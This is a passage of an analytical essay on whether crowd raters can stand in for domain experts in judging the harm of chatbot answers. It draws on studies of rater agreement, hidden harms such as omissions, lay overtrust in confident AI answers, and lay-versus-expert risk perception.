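Two of the researchers had also classified the uses themselves and agreed with GPT-4 on only 85%. An academic who specialises in the AI Act confirmed that GPT-4 had wrongly labelled the rest low risk instead of high risk. That makes about 21 errors, but the workers' majority disagreed with GPT-4 on only ten uses, so the majority must have accepted at least eleven or so wrong labels.

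A job title or a course is weak evidence that someone can recognise a particular harm. Researchers could instead test would-be experts on items with known answers. A pharmacist who can't spot the danger in the Paxlovid answer, even with an interaction database, shouldn't set the standard for that kind of item.

### Noise, ambiguity or principle

What to do about disagreement between properly qualified experts depends on its cause. Some of it is noise, because experts are inconsistent even with themselves. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, asked experts to score business proposals again about three months after the first time. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point. (All the percentages reported are multiples of an eighth, so the sample may have been very small.)

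If the disagreement were all noise, averaging more experts would fix it, but every severity rating would need 18 psychiatrists. Having each expert rate some items twice would take less work, and would show first how much of the disagreement is noise. The three psychiatrists rated each answer only once, so the study can't separate noise from stable differences between them.

Raters can also disagree because a question has more than one reasonable reading. In one of the political science tasks, the three student researchers rewrote the instructions with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, and their agreement with one another rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. They had labelled the same texts before, so familiarity may account for some of the improvement.

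Something similar may have happened with VERA-MH, a test of how chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) describes an early round in which clinicians' ratings matched on only 36% to 48% of conversations, depending on the question. The developers later narrowed the questions and arranged them in a fixed flow. *VERA-MH* (2026) reports that trained clinicians rating the same conversations reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77. In the validation study, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), they judged, among other things, whether the chatbot detected a possible risk, asked about it and guided the user to human help.

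Clinicians can agree about suicide risk when the questions are specific enough. Jafari and colleagues warn that longer training might only make experts conform to each other, which is a fair concern about validity. But VERA-MH casts doubt on their stronger claim that better measurement couldn't remove the disagreement they found.

When experts understand a question differently, averaging their ratings produces a stable result that doesn't answer any one version of the question. It is better to rewrite the question first and then report any remaining ambiguity. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* proposes reporting that ambiguity with upper and lower bounds. If 50 out of 1,000 answers are clearly harmful and another 30 could reasonably be judged either way, the harmful share is between 5% and 8%.

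The remaining possibility is that experts understand the question in the same way but have different principles. Psychiatrist C thinks a chatbot should always state that it isn't a professional, while psychiatrist A thinks a referral is enough. Averaging C's 2 and A's 4 gives a 3, which in the rubric means an answer with a partial disclaimer that is still slightly too directive. Neither psychiatrist thought that about the answer, so a crowd average of 3 would match the experts' mean without reflecting either expert's judgement.

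Even this dispute comes partly from the rubric's wording. A 2 describes an answer that has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment, while a 4 requires a clear statement of the AI's role. An answer that has no disclaimer but doesn't overstep fits neither description. The psychiatrists would probably have agreed much more if the rubric had asked separately whether the answer contains a disclaimer and whether it oversteps. They could then have argued openly about whether a missing disclaimer is a serious fault.

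Experts' stated principles may also be a poor guide to how they rate. Lin and colleagues tried to make an AI model reproduce the scores of nine experts. Adding the experts' own written criteria made the model less accurate for seven of them. The criteria may have been rationalisations after the fact, although the model was small and may have used them badly. The psychiatrists' interviews also took place after the ratings, so their explanations may be rationalisations too.

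When experts still differ on principle, someone has to choose between their views, and averaging their ratings hides that choice. Jafari and colleagues suggest that experts state their approach before rating, that researchers keep the ratings from each approach separate, and that disagreement lead to further human review. This seems better than averaging, but a company must still decide whether to release an answer that one psychiatrist accepts and another rejects. The public has a legitimate say in such decisions, and may mean something different by "risk" than experts do.

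### Standards that don't depend on opinion

Some parts of a harm rating can be checked without polling experts. Anyone can check whether a chatbot's answer states that it comes from an AI, or whether the crisis line it recommends exists. A pharmacist can look up in a reference work whether Paxlovid interacts with verapamil. Experts write these works and sometimes make mistakes, but a reader can trace a disputed entry to the evidence, which isn't possible with a score of 3 out of 5.

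Later outcomes can show that a whole profession is wrong, even if its members agree perfectly. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of suicide risk assessment in which clinical judgement did only marginally better than chance.

Outcomes are much harder to use for chatbot answers. Researchers rarely learn what a user did next, and serious harm is rare and difficult to trace to one answer. The effects can also take years to appear, as when false reassurance delays treatment. Incident reports are more promising because some record a death, an injury or a financial loss, though reviewers still disagree about the severity of many incidents.

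Facts and outcomes also can't settle every difference of principle. Suppose a trial found that explicit disclaimers make users less dependent on a chatbot but cause more of them to leave the conversation before getting help. Psychiatrists A and C could both accept that result and still disagree about whether chatbots should use disclaimers.

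## What do raters without domain knowledge miss?

A visible harm is one that any attentive reader can recognise from the item itself. Anyone can see that a chatbot has insulted a user or that a picture is gory. Hidden harms may look like good answers to anyone who doesn't know the subject:

- A medical answer recommends a dose that suits most adults but would poison someone with failing kidneys.
- A piece of code pastes whatever a visitor types straight into a database query. It works in every demonstration, but an attacker could use it to read the whole database.
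- A legal answer tells a tenant that they have six years to bring a claim, when the law allows one.

Whether a harm is hidden depends on the reader. A programmer would probably spot the insecure query at once but overlook the dose.

Some hidden harms come from what an answer leaves out. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) gives two examples. In one, a self-described alcoholic asks how to quit drinking, and the chatbot doesn't mention that alcohol withdrawal can be physically dangerous. In the other, a parent asks how to manage a child's fever, and the chatbot doesn't mention that a baby under three months with a temperature above 38°C needs emergency care.

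Omissions are harder to catch than false statements because there is no sentence to check. A rater can look up Paxlovid and verapamil in a drug interaction database because the answer names both, but nothing in the answer about the child's fever would prompt a rater to wonder how old the child is.

Omissions are also common. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) compares Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in search results, against physicians' lists of what a good medical answer should contain. Missing content accounted for 89% of the accuracy points the overviews lost and incorrect statements for 11%, though many of the omissions were presumably harmless.

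An experiment in *LexPilot* (2026), a test of legal chatbots, suggests that laypeople have trouble telling which facts matter. Eight law students and eight other undergraduates read the facts of real civil cases for two minutes, then described each case from memory to a legal assistant. Their messages were similar in length, but the law students included 86.6% of the details that experts considered essential, and the others 68.1%. Someone who doesn't know that a fact matters is unlikely to notice when an answer ignores it. But the groups were small, and the students were writing questions, not rating answers.

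### One hundred answers

Suppose a panel of experts reads 100 chatbot answers and correctly calls 20 of them harmful. A crowd flags exactly the 15 whose harm is visible without domain knowledge and misses the other five.

The crowd and the panel agree on 95 of the 100 answers. Since the crowd flags 15% and the panel 20%, we would expect them to agree on 71% by chance, so kappa (agreement beyond chance) is (0.95 − 0.71)/(1 − 0.71) = 0.83, which is "almost perfect" on the usual scale. The crowd raises no false alarms, but it finds none of the hidden harms.

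The crowd can even do better than another expert on these statistics:

| Rater | Visible harms found | Hidden harms found | False alarms | Agreement with the panel | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd | 15 of 15 | 0 of 5 | 0 | 95% | 0.83 |
| Another expert | 14 of 15 | 4 of 5 | 4 | 94% | 0.82 |

The expert finds four hidden harms that the crowd misses and raises four false alarms. A safety team would probably think that trade well worth making, even though the crowd could replace this expert by the usual test. Recruiting more workers wouldn't help, because they would lack the same knowledge and make the same mistakes.

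Suppose the developer uses the crowd's flags to remove 12 of the 15 visible harms. The crowd's estimate of the harm rate falls from 15% to 3%, while the true rate falls from 20% to 8%. Agreement stays at 95% because the crowd still misses the same five harmful answers, but kappa drops to 0.52. If the developer also removed the last three visible harms, the crowd would call the chatbot completely safe, and agreement would still be 95%.

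Reiter's *Are Experts Needed in Human Evaluation?* describes a 2023 study in which therapists and laypeople rated AI-written replies that reflected a patient's words back to them. The two groups' ratings correlated at 0.74 for replies from GPT-2 but only 0.44 for replies from its successor, GPT-3. Reiter suggests that the newer model's problems were subtler, or that its fluency misled the laypeople. Another possible reason is that GPT-3's replies varied less in quality, which lowers a correlation. Whatever the reason, laypeople's agreement with experts about one model may not extend to a better one.

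Ratings of a text can also depend on the other texts in the test. The study included replies written by therapists, and both groups judged these more harshly when they appeared alongside GPT-3's replies than alongside GPT-2's. The effect was considerably stronger among laypeople.

### Lay ratings of medical answers

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer the public, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians judged the accuracy of the AI's answers. In one experiment, 96 laypeople each rated ten answers without knowing whether a doctor or GPT-3 had written them.

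| Answers | Laypeople who called them valid | Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | Willingness to follow the advice (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Doctors | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |

The laypeople rated the accurate AI answers slightly higher than the inaccurate ones. But using "not valid" ratings as a warning flag would have caught only 13% of the low-accuracy AI answers, while flagging 19% of the doctors' answers.

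The study probably exaggerates how often laypeople accepted wrong answers, because its "low accuracy" category was broad. An answer counted as low accuracy if three physicians said it might be accurate and the fourth said it was. These physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers. When six other physicians rated answers from AI and from doctors without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy. The laypeople may therefore have been right to accept some of the "low accuracy" answers.

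Lay ratings also distinguish poorly between newer models. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, the raters assessed 90 answers from ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5. The physicians' ratings clearly separated the three models, while the laypeople liked them all about equally. Laypeople tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated them more accurate and complete, but they tended to trust Gemini's more accurate answers more. Because the two groups answered different questions, the study can't show how many harmful answers the laypeople would have missed.

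*Evaluating large language models in pediatric fever management* compares how doctors and patients' relatives rated language models. The doctors scored every model higher for accuracy than for its other qualities. The relatives' scores did not differ significantly between qualities for any model. The relatives may have scored every quality from one general impression of each model, although a small sample could also have hidden real differences.

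Raters with general medical training also miss some errors. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025) had three physicians look for factual errors in ChatGPT's 2023 answers to 70 real questions about medicines, nearly all asked by doctors.

- A specialist in clinical pharmacology with 23 years' experience found errors in 55.7% of the answers.
- A doctor in the fourth year of specialist training found errors in 32.9%.
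- A doctor in the first year of specialist training found errors in 45.7%.

If the specialist was right every time, the fourth-year doctor missed errors in at least 16 of 39 faulty answers. The least experienced doctor found more errors than the fourth-year one, but the study had only one person at each level, so it can't show how experience affects detection. But many studies would have treated all three as interchangeable experts.

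How many dangerous answers there are to miss is disputed. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a review of earlier research, reports that clinicians generally found no major harmful errors, though they did rate a few answers as potentially harmful. *Does the Citation Matter?* suggests that the result depends on how specific the check is. On a general check for incorrect information, 93.4% of the AI Overviews passed. But for 2,065 questions, physicians had named a particular false or dangerous claim that an answer should avoid, such as advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. On these questions, 22.2% of the overviews made at least one such claim. Among overviews that had passed the general check, the figure was 28%. (It can be higher than the overall figure if the general check covered only some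 of the questions.)

### Does confident wording win people over?

In *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024), laypeople who didn't know the source were more willing to act on an AI model's legal advice than on lawyers' advice, possibly because lawyers tend to hedge, giving both sides of an argument and warning against certainty. The AI's advice was harder to read, averaging 72 on a scale of text difficulty compared with 57 for the lawyers, so simpler language can't explain the preference. But the experiment didn't vary confidence separately from everything else, and the AI's advice may have been good.

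*When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes an experiment that did vary confidence. Participants saw right and wrong chatbot answers about gardening, maths and medicine, with an indicator that showed high or low confidence. When the researchers revealed which answers were right, trust in the wrong answers fell by 1.42 points on average, so people had probably believed many of them. Across all answers, trust fell by 0.57 points when the indicator had shown high confidence and by 0.41 when it had shown low confidence. High confidence may have made answers more believable at first, but the difference is small.

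Wrong answers can be persuasive even without explanations or sources. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people who saw only an AI model's answers agreed with 78.2% of the wrong ones and 67.2% of the right ones. They were also more confident and spent less time on the question when the AI was wrong.

The researchers deliberately chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants answered correctly, and they warn that the result probably doesn't generalise. The result is still relevant to hidden harms, because most people also misjudge those. When the AI was wrong, participants were right only 21.8% of the time, so a majority vote would probably have done worse.

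All these participants were deciding whether to believe an answer. Raters whose job is to look for harm may be more suspicious, but they can't identify which confident answer is wrong by suspicion alone.

### When knowledge is only part of the difference

Crowds also disagree with experts about items that seem to need little specialist knowledge. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, three experts and a crowd rated 200 text conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. As an earlier section mentioned, the crowd gave higher ratings on 18 of 21 aspects of empathy. The median agreement between experts (weighted kappa) was 0.58, but the results varied a great deal:

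| What the raters judged | Agreement between pairs of experts | Agreement between crowd and experts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth or concern | 0.35 to 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Practical advice | 0.69 to 0.81 | 0.34 |
| Whether the reply would make the person feel validated | 0.59 to 0.69 | 0.19 |
| Dismissal of the person's emotions | 0.35 to 0.51 | 0.12 |

(The last column compares the crowd with the experts' median rating, which slightly favours the crowd.)

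Expertise probably explains some of the gap. In one conversation, the supporter replied, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it turns a personal trouble into something that everyone experiences. One worker agreed, but three others thought it validated the person's emotions, encouraged them to say more, or showed understanding. At least one worker saw validation or understanding in 48% of the replies that the experts considered dismissive, while no two experts disagreed in this way.

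But the crowd also did poorly at judging whether a reply contains practical advice, which takes no training in counselling. Carelessness or a different use of the rating scale seems a better explanation for that result than a lack of expertise.

It is also unclear whether the experts were right. In one of the study's datasets, the people who had described their problems also reported how the replies made them feel. On six of nine questions, the crowd's ratings were closer to these reports than the experts' were, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. The researchers suspect that both the crowd workers and the people seeking support gave inflated ratings because they wanted to seem agreeable. That may be true, but a person's own report of whether a reply made them feel understood is hard to overrule, so the crowd's higher ratings can't all count as errors.

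Pictures raise a similar problem. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, compared crowd ratings of AI-generated images, on a harm scale from 0 to 4, with "safe" or "unsafe" labels from raters who followed detailed guidelines. They calculated how often an unsafe image got a higher crowd score than a safe one, with ties counting as failures. They combined this with a measure of whether each step up the crowd's scale made an "unsafe" label more likely. The ranges below cover different ethnic, age and gender groups of crowd raters:

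| Type of harm | Unsafe image scored higher than safe one | Combined measure (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 62% to 69% | 0.44 to 0.59 |
| Violence | 50% to 55% | 0.33 to 0.39 |
| Bias | 46% to 54% | 0.27 to 0.37 |

Mishra and colleagues say the figures for bias are low because bias is harder to judge objectively. A stereotype can also be a hidden harm, since people who don't know it may see an ordinary picture. If so, raters from groups that are often stereotyped might recognise bias better. Latinx and Black raters did score highest of the five ethnic groups on bias, but they scored only 0.30, compared with 0.27 for the lowest group.

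Missing knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because the crowd's scores tracked the reference labels only slightly better for violence than for bias, and violence is usually easy to see. People can notice the same injury and disagree about how harmful the picture is. For example, an image for the prompt "stubbed toe nothing gory" received every score from 0 to 4 across its 35 raters. The reference labels are also a rough standard for severity, because they record only whether an image is safe.

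*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson et al., 2025) tests whether chatbots help users stay in control of their own lives, for instance by asking clarifying questions or leaving important decisions to the user. An AI model judged the chatbots' answers, and 468 crowd workers rated 900 of them, about five workers to an answer. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.32 between one worker and the average of the others, and 0.58 between the AI judge and the workers' average.

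When Sturgeon and colleagues reviewed cases where the AI judge and the workers disagreed, they usually sided with the AI. They suspect the workers lacked either knowledge or time. But they had also designed the AI judge's scoring rules, so their siding with it is weak evidence that the workers were wrong, and no independent experts rated the answers.

In one test, the chatbot should correct a false claim in the user's message, and the AI judge's materials identify that claim. The researchers made the workers' materials as similar to the judge's as possible, so the workers presumably also saw which claim was false. If they still disagreed with the AI judge on that test, it was probably not because they didn't know the facts.

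### How much do training and reference material help?

Researchers can give a crowd some of the knowledge it lacks, but the study of empathy suggests that training may not be enough. In one of its datasets, workers who had received an hour of training still fell short of the experts in judging whether a reply explored the other person's feelings (0.51, compared with 0.74 to 0.84 between experts).

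The full results are more encouraging. On the three questions for which workers had this training, their agreement with the experts was 0.70, 0.51 and 0.37, compared with a median of about 0.26 on the other 18 questions. The trained workers answered different questions about different conversations, on a simpler scale, so training may not explain the higher agreement. They were also still more generous than the experts, judging that a reply strongly communicated understanding in 50% of conversations, while the experts did so in 20%.

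More time and clearer questions may also help, as the earlier examples of translation errors and TikTok comments suggest. But a rater who didn't already know that infants with a fever need emergency care wouldn't learn it from either change.

Criteria written by experts could show what raters without domain knowledge miss. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, asked five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten people who had used such professionals' services to write criteria for judging AI answers. Participants wrote some criteria after seeing only the prompts, then refined or added to them after reading three answers to each prompt.

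| Topic of the criteria | Experts' average number, before and after reading | Lay users' average number, before and after reading |
|---|---|---|
| Diet safety | 1.2, 2.0 | 0, 0 |
| Correct allergens | 1.6, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 |
| Other health considerations | 1.8, 1.2 | 2.2, 1.2 |
| Layout of nutrition answers | 0, 1.4 | 1.8, 1.6 |
| Mathematical concepts | 0.8, 0.8 | 0, 0 |

The lay users thought about health but wrote no criteria about unsafe diets. When an AI answer about weight loss recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling, a dietitian added a criterion that answers should include neither. One lay user wanted more explanation of which diets help people lose weight and which help build muscle. The experts wrote nothing about the layout of nutrition answers until they had seen some. These averages are rough because each group had five people per subject. Nobody tested whether the lay users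 could recognise a dangerous diet if asked to look for one.

After reading the answers, all the groups began to write criteria about things the answers already contained. This could make omissions even harder to catch, because reading an answer that leaves out a warning won't remind anyone that the warning is necessary. It therefore helps to have experts write criteria before anyone reads the answers, and Szymanski and colleagues recommend involving them at that stage.

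Non-experts can apply many of the criteria that experts write. One dietitian specified that recommended cereals should have less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar, which anyone can check on the packet. A pharmacist could write that an answer about Paxlovid and verapamil must warn of low blood pressure, and a crowd worker could check whether it does.

The physicians' lists in *Does the Citation Matter?* show how many dangerous claims this approach can uncover, but not how accurately laypeople would apply the lists. A list also covers only the dangers its writers anticipated.

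Raters could also consult an AI model. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), people answered questions, saw a model's answers, and could then revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 63.0% to 69.0%, but their average confidence rose more, from 66.7% to 77.7%. When they also saw how confident the model was, their accuracy rose from 62.4% to 69.9% and their confidence from 68.5% to 84.5%. Today's models are much better, so the gain in accuracy might now be larger. But overconfident raters may be less likely to refer a doubtful answer to a specialist.

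Warnings can lower this confidence, but not necessarily more where it is misplaced. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people who used an AI model rated their confidence in their final answers at 4.25 out of 5. Two ways of displaying the model's uncertainty lowered this to 4.09 and 3.96. People were more confident when the model was right than when it was wrong, with or without the displays, and the displays didn't significantly widen the gap.

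## Do laypeople and experts mean the same thing by risk and harm?

People can agree on every fact about a hazard and still disagree about how risky it is. When a crowd's harm scores differ from experts' scores, the crowd may have missed a hidden harm, or it may mean something different by "harm" or "risk".

Psychologists compared lay and expert judgements of risk long before anyone rated chatbot answers. *Rating the Risks*, by Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein, describes a study in which four groups judged the risk of 30 activities and technologies, such as swimming, surgery, handguns and nuclear power. Three groups were laypeople (members of the League of Women Voters, a US civic organisation; students; and members of a club for business and professional people), and the fourth was a small group of professional experts. Each person gave the least risky item a 10 and scored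 the rest in proportion, so an item scored 200 was judged twenty times as risky as the least risky one.

The psychologists found estimates of annual deaths for 25 of the 30 items. The experts' ratings followed these estimates closely, with a correlation of 0.92 (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2009, *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*). The correlations for the three lay groups were only 0.50 to 0.62. League members and students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest item, while the experts thought it much less risky.

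All four groups also rated each hazard on nine characteristics, including whether people face it voluntarily, whether they can control it and how much they dread it. The experts and the laypeople largely agreed on these ratings, and both saw nuclear power as involuntary, uncontrollable, dreaded and potentially catastrophic. But none of the nine characteristics was related to the experts' risk ratings, whereas the League members' and students' risk ratings could be predicted almost perfectly from dread, the likelihood that a mishap would kill, and their own estimates of deaths in a normal year and in a disastrous one.

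The experts apparently took "risk" to mean deaths per year, while the laypeople took it to mean something broader. Someone who rates nuclear power as riskier than swimming may still have an accurate idea of how many people drown. Annual deaths are therefore a fair check on the experts' ratings but not on the laypeople's.

Some of the disagreement was factual all the same. Almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power if the next year turned out to be a disastrous one, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000. An official safety study had put the worst credible accident at 3,300 deaths. (That figure covered only prompt deaths, so respondents who were thinking of later cancers may have been less wrong than they look.)

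### Are experts' risk judgements more accurate?

Many researchers took these results to show that experts judge risk better than the public. But *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) reviewed nine studies and found little evidence that experts judge risk differently from the public, or more accurately.

The first conclusion is surprising because most of the studies had reported differences, generally with the experts seeing less risk. Rowe and Wright object that expertise may not be the cause, since experts also tend to differ from the public in age, sex and education, all of which are related to how people judge risk. A later study of the millennium bug, a software fault that people feared would disrupt computers in 2000, had the same problem. In that study, 93% of the experts were men and 88% were highly educated, compared with 63% and 41% of the laypeople.

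The second conclusion mostly reflects missing data. Slovic and his colleagues' study was the only one of its kind that had checked both groups against real death rates, and Wright and colleagues list several weaknesses in it. It had 15 experts, who were very unlikely to have been experts on all the hazards, which ranged from mountain climbing to spray cans. The laypeople were asked about "risk", so they had no reason to think their answers would be compared with death rates.

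The experts gave 26 of the 30 hazards higher scores than any lay group did, but even this may mean little. Everyone had to give the least risky item a 10, so anyone who spread the hazards over a wider range, as the experts did, would give most of them higher scores. The review therefore shows that the experts' superiority was unproven, but it does not show that laypeople were equally good.

Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002) ran a fairer test in *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgments*. Their experts were life insurance underwriters, whose job is to assess how likely applicants are to die. The underwriters and a group of university students estimated how likely people are to die from various conditions, and how likely each condition is to kill someone who has it. These questions were about frequencies, so they meant the same thing to both groups.

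Overall, the underwriters judged the risks of lethal events only slightly better than the students. Both groups put the events in roughly the right order, and both overestimated the chances of dying. The students' direct estimates were no worse than the underwriters'. The underwriters were better at comparing pairs of events, for example at judging how many times more deaths one causes than the other, but both groups underestimated these ratios.

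If researchers had used the underwriters as the reference standard, these common errors would have made the students look more accurate than they were.

Wright and colleagues think the underwriters did so poorly because their work gives them little chance to learn from mistakes. They may discover a bad decision only when a customer dies 20 years into a policy. Trainers assess junior underwriters by how closely their judgements match those of senior ones, which produces agreement but can't correct errors the senior underwriters already make. Weather forecasters, by contrast, soon find out whether it rained, and their probabilities are very accurate.

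On this view, experts judge risk well when the task resembles their normal work and they have had good data or feedback to learn from. *Aviation Risk Perception* (Thomson, Önkal and colleagues, 2004) supports this view. It compared 36 experienced helicopter pilots with 28 trainees. All were Turkish men from the same military academy, which removes most of the differences between groups that Rowe and Wright had complained about, though the trainees were about eleven years younger. After every accident, a committee investigates and sends its report to all units, so pilots regularly learn what goes wrong.

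Pilots and trainees rated the riskiness of 13 kinds of incident from 0 to 100, and the pilots' ratings correlated more closely with the incidents' true frequencies. Trainees gave significantly higher ratings than pilots to five kinds, including electrical failures (49.8 against 29.6) and bird strikes (46.3 against 30.3), and four of those five were among the rarest. But both groups were again rating riskiness, not frequency. Frequency is the wrong standard for judging a trainee who rated lightning highly because of what happens when it strikes, as some may have done.

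These studies give reason to ask how the experts in an AI evaluation learned their judgement. A psychiatrist who rates chatbot answers about suicide rarely finds out what happened to the user, and so gets little feedback on how likely an answer is to cause harm. A pharmacist checking a drug interaction is better placed, because the evidence is already in reference works. The underwriter study doesn't suggest that students would have noticed the danger in the Paxlovid answer, because estimating how often people die from well-known causes is a different task from recognising a danger they have never heard of.

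### How the public and AI experts judge AI

Research on attitudes to AI uses much the same method. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,110 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts about 71 short scenarios, such as "AI creates many jobs" and "AI considers humans as a threat". Each person rated 15 of the scenarios for likelihood, risk, benefit and valence (how positive or negative the scenario seemed overall).

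The experts considered the developments more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did, and felt more positive about them overall. A study that reported only correlations could miss such a gap, because correlations don't measure differences in how high the two groups' ratings are.

Different values are unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the groups disagreed even about likelihood, which is a factual question.

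The experts' averages for single scenarios were probably fairly noisy. The 119 experts rated 15 scenarios each, so each scenario got about 25 expert ratings, compared with about 235 from the public. If the experts' ratings of a scenario had a standard deviation of 50 points, their average could be 20 points off. The overall pattern is therefore more trustworthy than the gap on any particular scenario.

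Brauner and colleagues also found that experts give risk less weight, relative to benefit, when they judge a scenario's overall value. As an invented example, suppose two people agree that a scenario has a benefit of 40 and a risk of 30, and each calculates its value by multiplying the risk by a weight and subtracting the result from the benefit. If one uses a weight of 0.5 and the other uses 1.5, they get values of +25 and −5. Teaching either of them more about AI wouldn't necessarily change the weight they use.

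The two groups had similar views on AI making medical diagnoses and on criminals using AI, but differed more on AI deciding legal cases or making political decisions. We would expect roughly this pattern if values explained part of the gap. Whether a machine should decide a court case depends partly on its accuracy, which an AI researcher may know, but also on who should have that power, which is a question outside AI research.

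### It depends which experts are asked

Brauner and colleagues' experts were academics who work on AI. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted 272 international experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* and got much more pessimistic answers. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give ratings and reasons anonymously, see one another's responses, and revise their ratings over several rounds.

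The experts estimated how severe the harm from 24 kinds of AI risk would be over five years. For 18 of the 24, they put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% or more if governments and companies carried on as before. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design.

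The two studies aren't directly comparable. Brauner and colleagues included pleasant scenarios, while Saeri and colleagues asked only about risks, and no members of the public answered the same questions as the 272 experts. But the studies do show that how the public compares with experts depends heavily on which experts are chosen. The public looks anxious compared with the German academics, but might look relaxed compared with the Delphi panel.

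Surveys of the US public show a similar pattern. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, Pew Research Center asked the public and AI experts the same questions in 2024. According to Communications of the ACM, Pew surveyed 5,410 adults and 1,013 experts, whom it found through AI conferences and defined as people "whose work or research relates to AI". Of these experts, 15% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 51% of the public.

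The technology experts in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *comparing general public views with expert opinions* were more pessimistic than the public on several issues:

| Survey and issue | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Pew: highly worried that AI will eliminate jobs | 56% | 25% |
| Pew: highly worried about bias | 55% | 55% |
| Pew: highly worried about inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
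| Imagining the Digital Future Center: negative effect on jobs | 55% | 43% |
| Imagining the Digital Future Center: negative effect on privacy | 66% | 79% |
| Imagining the Digital Future Center: negative effect on wealth inequality | 37% | 70% |

On privacy, the surveys even reached opposite results. Pew found the public more worried than experts about misuse of personal data, whereas the Imagining the Digital Future Center found experts more negative than the public about AI's effect on privacy. The surveys asked different questions of different experts, which may explain part of the disagreement.

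Pew's figures also let us check part of Rowe and Wright's objection. Women were more concerned than men in both groups, and most of Pew's experts seem to have been men:

| More concerned than excited | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 46% | 11% |
| Women | 55% | 24% |

If half of the experts had been women, the share of experts who were more concerned than excited would have been about 17% or 18% instead of 15%. Sex therefore explains only a small part of the 36-point gap.

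Personal interest may explain more. Among the experts, 76% expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public, and 43% of the public expected it to harm them. Both groups could be right about their own prospects. An expert with a well-paid job in AI and a call-centre worker might agree on how many jobs AI will eliminate and still have good reasons to feel differently about it.

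Experts were similarly divided among themselves. Among those at universities, 60% had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. A researcher who chose industry experts would therefore set a different standard from one who chose academics, even if both groups were equally qualified.

### Two judgements in one score

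A harm rating has a factual part and a value part. The factual part covers what happened or could happen, how likely it is and how many people it affects. The value part covers how bad that would be and how much weight each affected person's interests should get. Suppose a landlord's AI system wrongly rejects 200 tenants. An investigator can find out how many of them lost a home as a result, but deciding whether this is worse than one person breaking a leg takes a value judgement.

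A single score mixes the two parts. In this invented example, three people judge the same chatbot answer, and each person's score is the probability of harm multiplied by how bad the harm would be:

| Rater | Probability of harm | Badness (0 to 100) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 20 | 2.0 |
| B | 2% | 100 | 2.0 |
| C | 2% | 20 | 0.4 |

Raters A and B agree only on the score. If a trial showed that the true probability was 2%, A's score should fall to 0.4 while B's stayed at 2, so they would no longer agree. Raters B and C accept the same facts, but their scores differ by a factor of five, and more evidence about the probability would not bring them closer.

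This distinction matters for whether crowds can replace experts because expertise helps more in judging how likely a harm is than how bad it would be. A pharmacist knows better than a patient how likely a drug is to cause dizziness, but it is much less obvious that the pharmacist knows better how bad it is to spend a month too dizzy to drive. People who would live with a harm have a claim to be heard on its severity, partly because they know their own lives and partly because others would be imposing the risk on them. If the experts' scores reflect their own values, a crowd that disagrees with them isn't necessarily wrong.

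Experts can also build values into a measure without saying so. In *Risk*, a guide to public controversies over hazards, Fischhoff gives the example of analysts who add up a project's total costs and benefits but don't remind readers that the totals ignore who bears the costs and who gains. He adds that even the most accomplished scientists are laypeople on the parts of a dispute outside their training.

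This argument has limits. It supports giving a voice to the people affected, but an online panel may contain few of them. Twenty crowd workers who own their homes, for example, have no special standing to judge how harmful it is to wrongly reject a tenant. The public's values can also rest on false beliefs. If someone dreads a technology because they expect it to kill 100,000 people, but it could kill at most a few thousand, correcting the estimate may change how much they dread it.

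### Can researchers separate facts from values?

A more basic objection is that the two parts can't be fully separated, because even a factual measure requires a choice about what to count. A count of deaths and a count of lost years of life can both be accurate, but only the first gives equal weight to the death of a child and the death of a 90-year-old.

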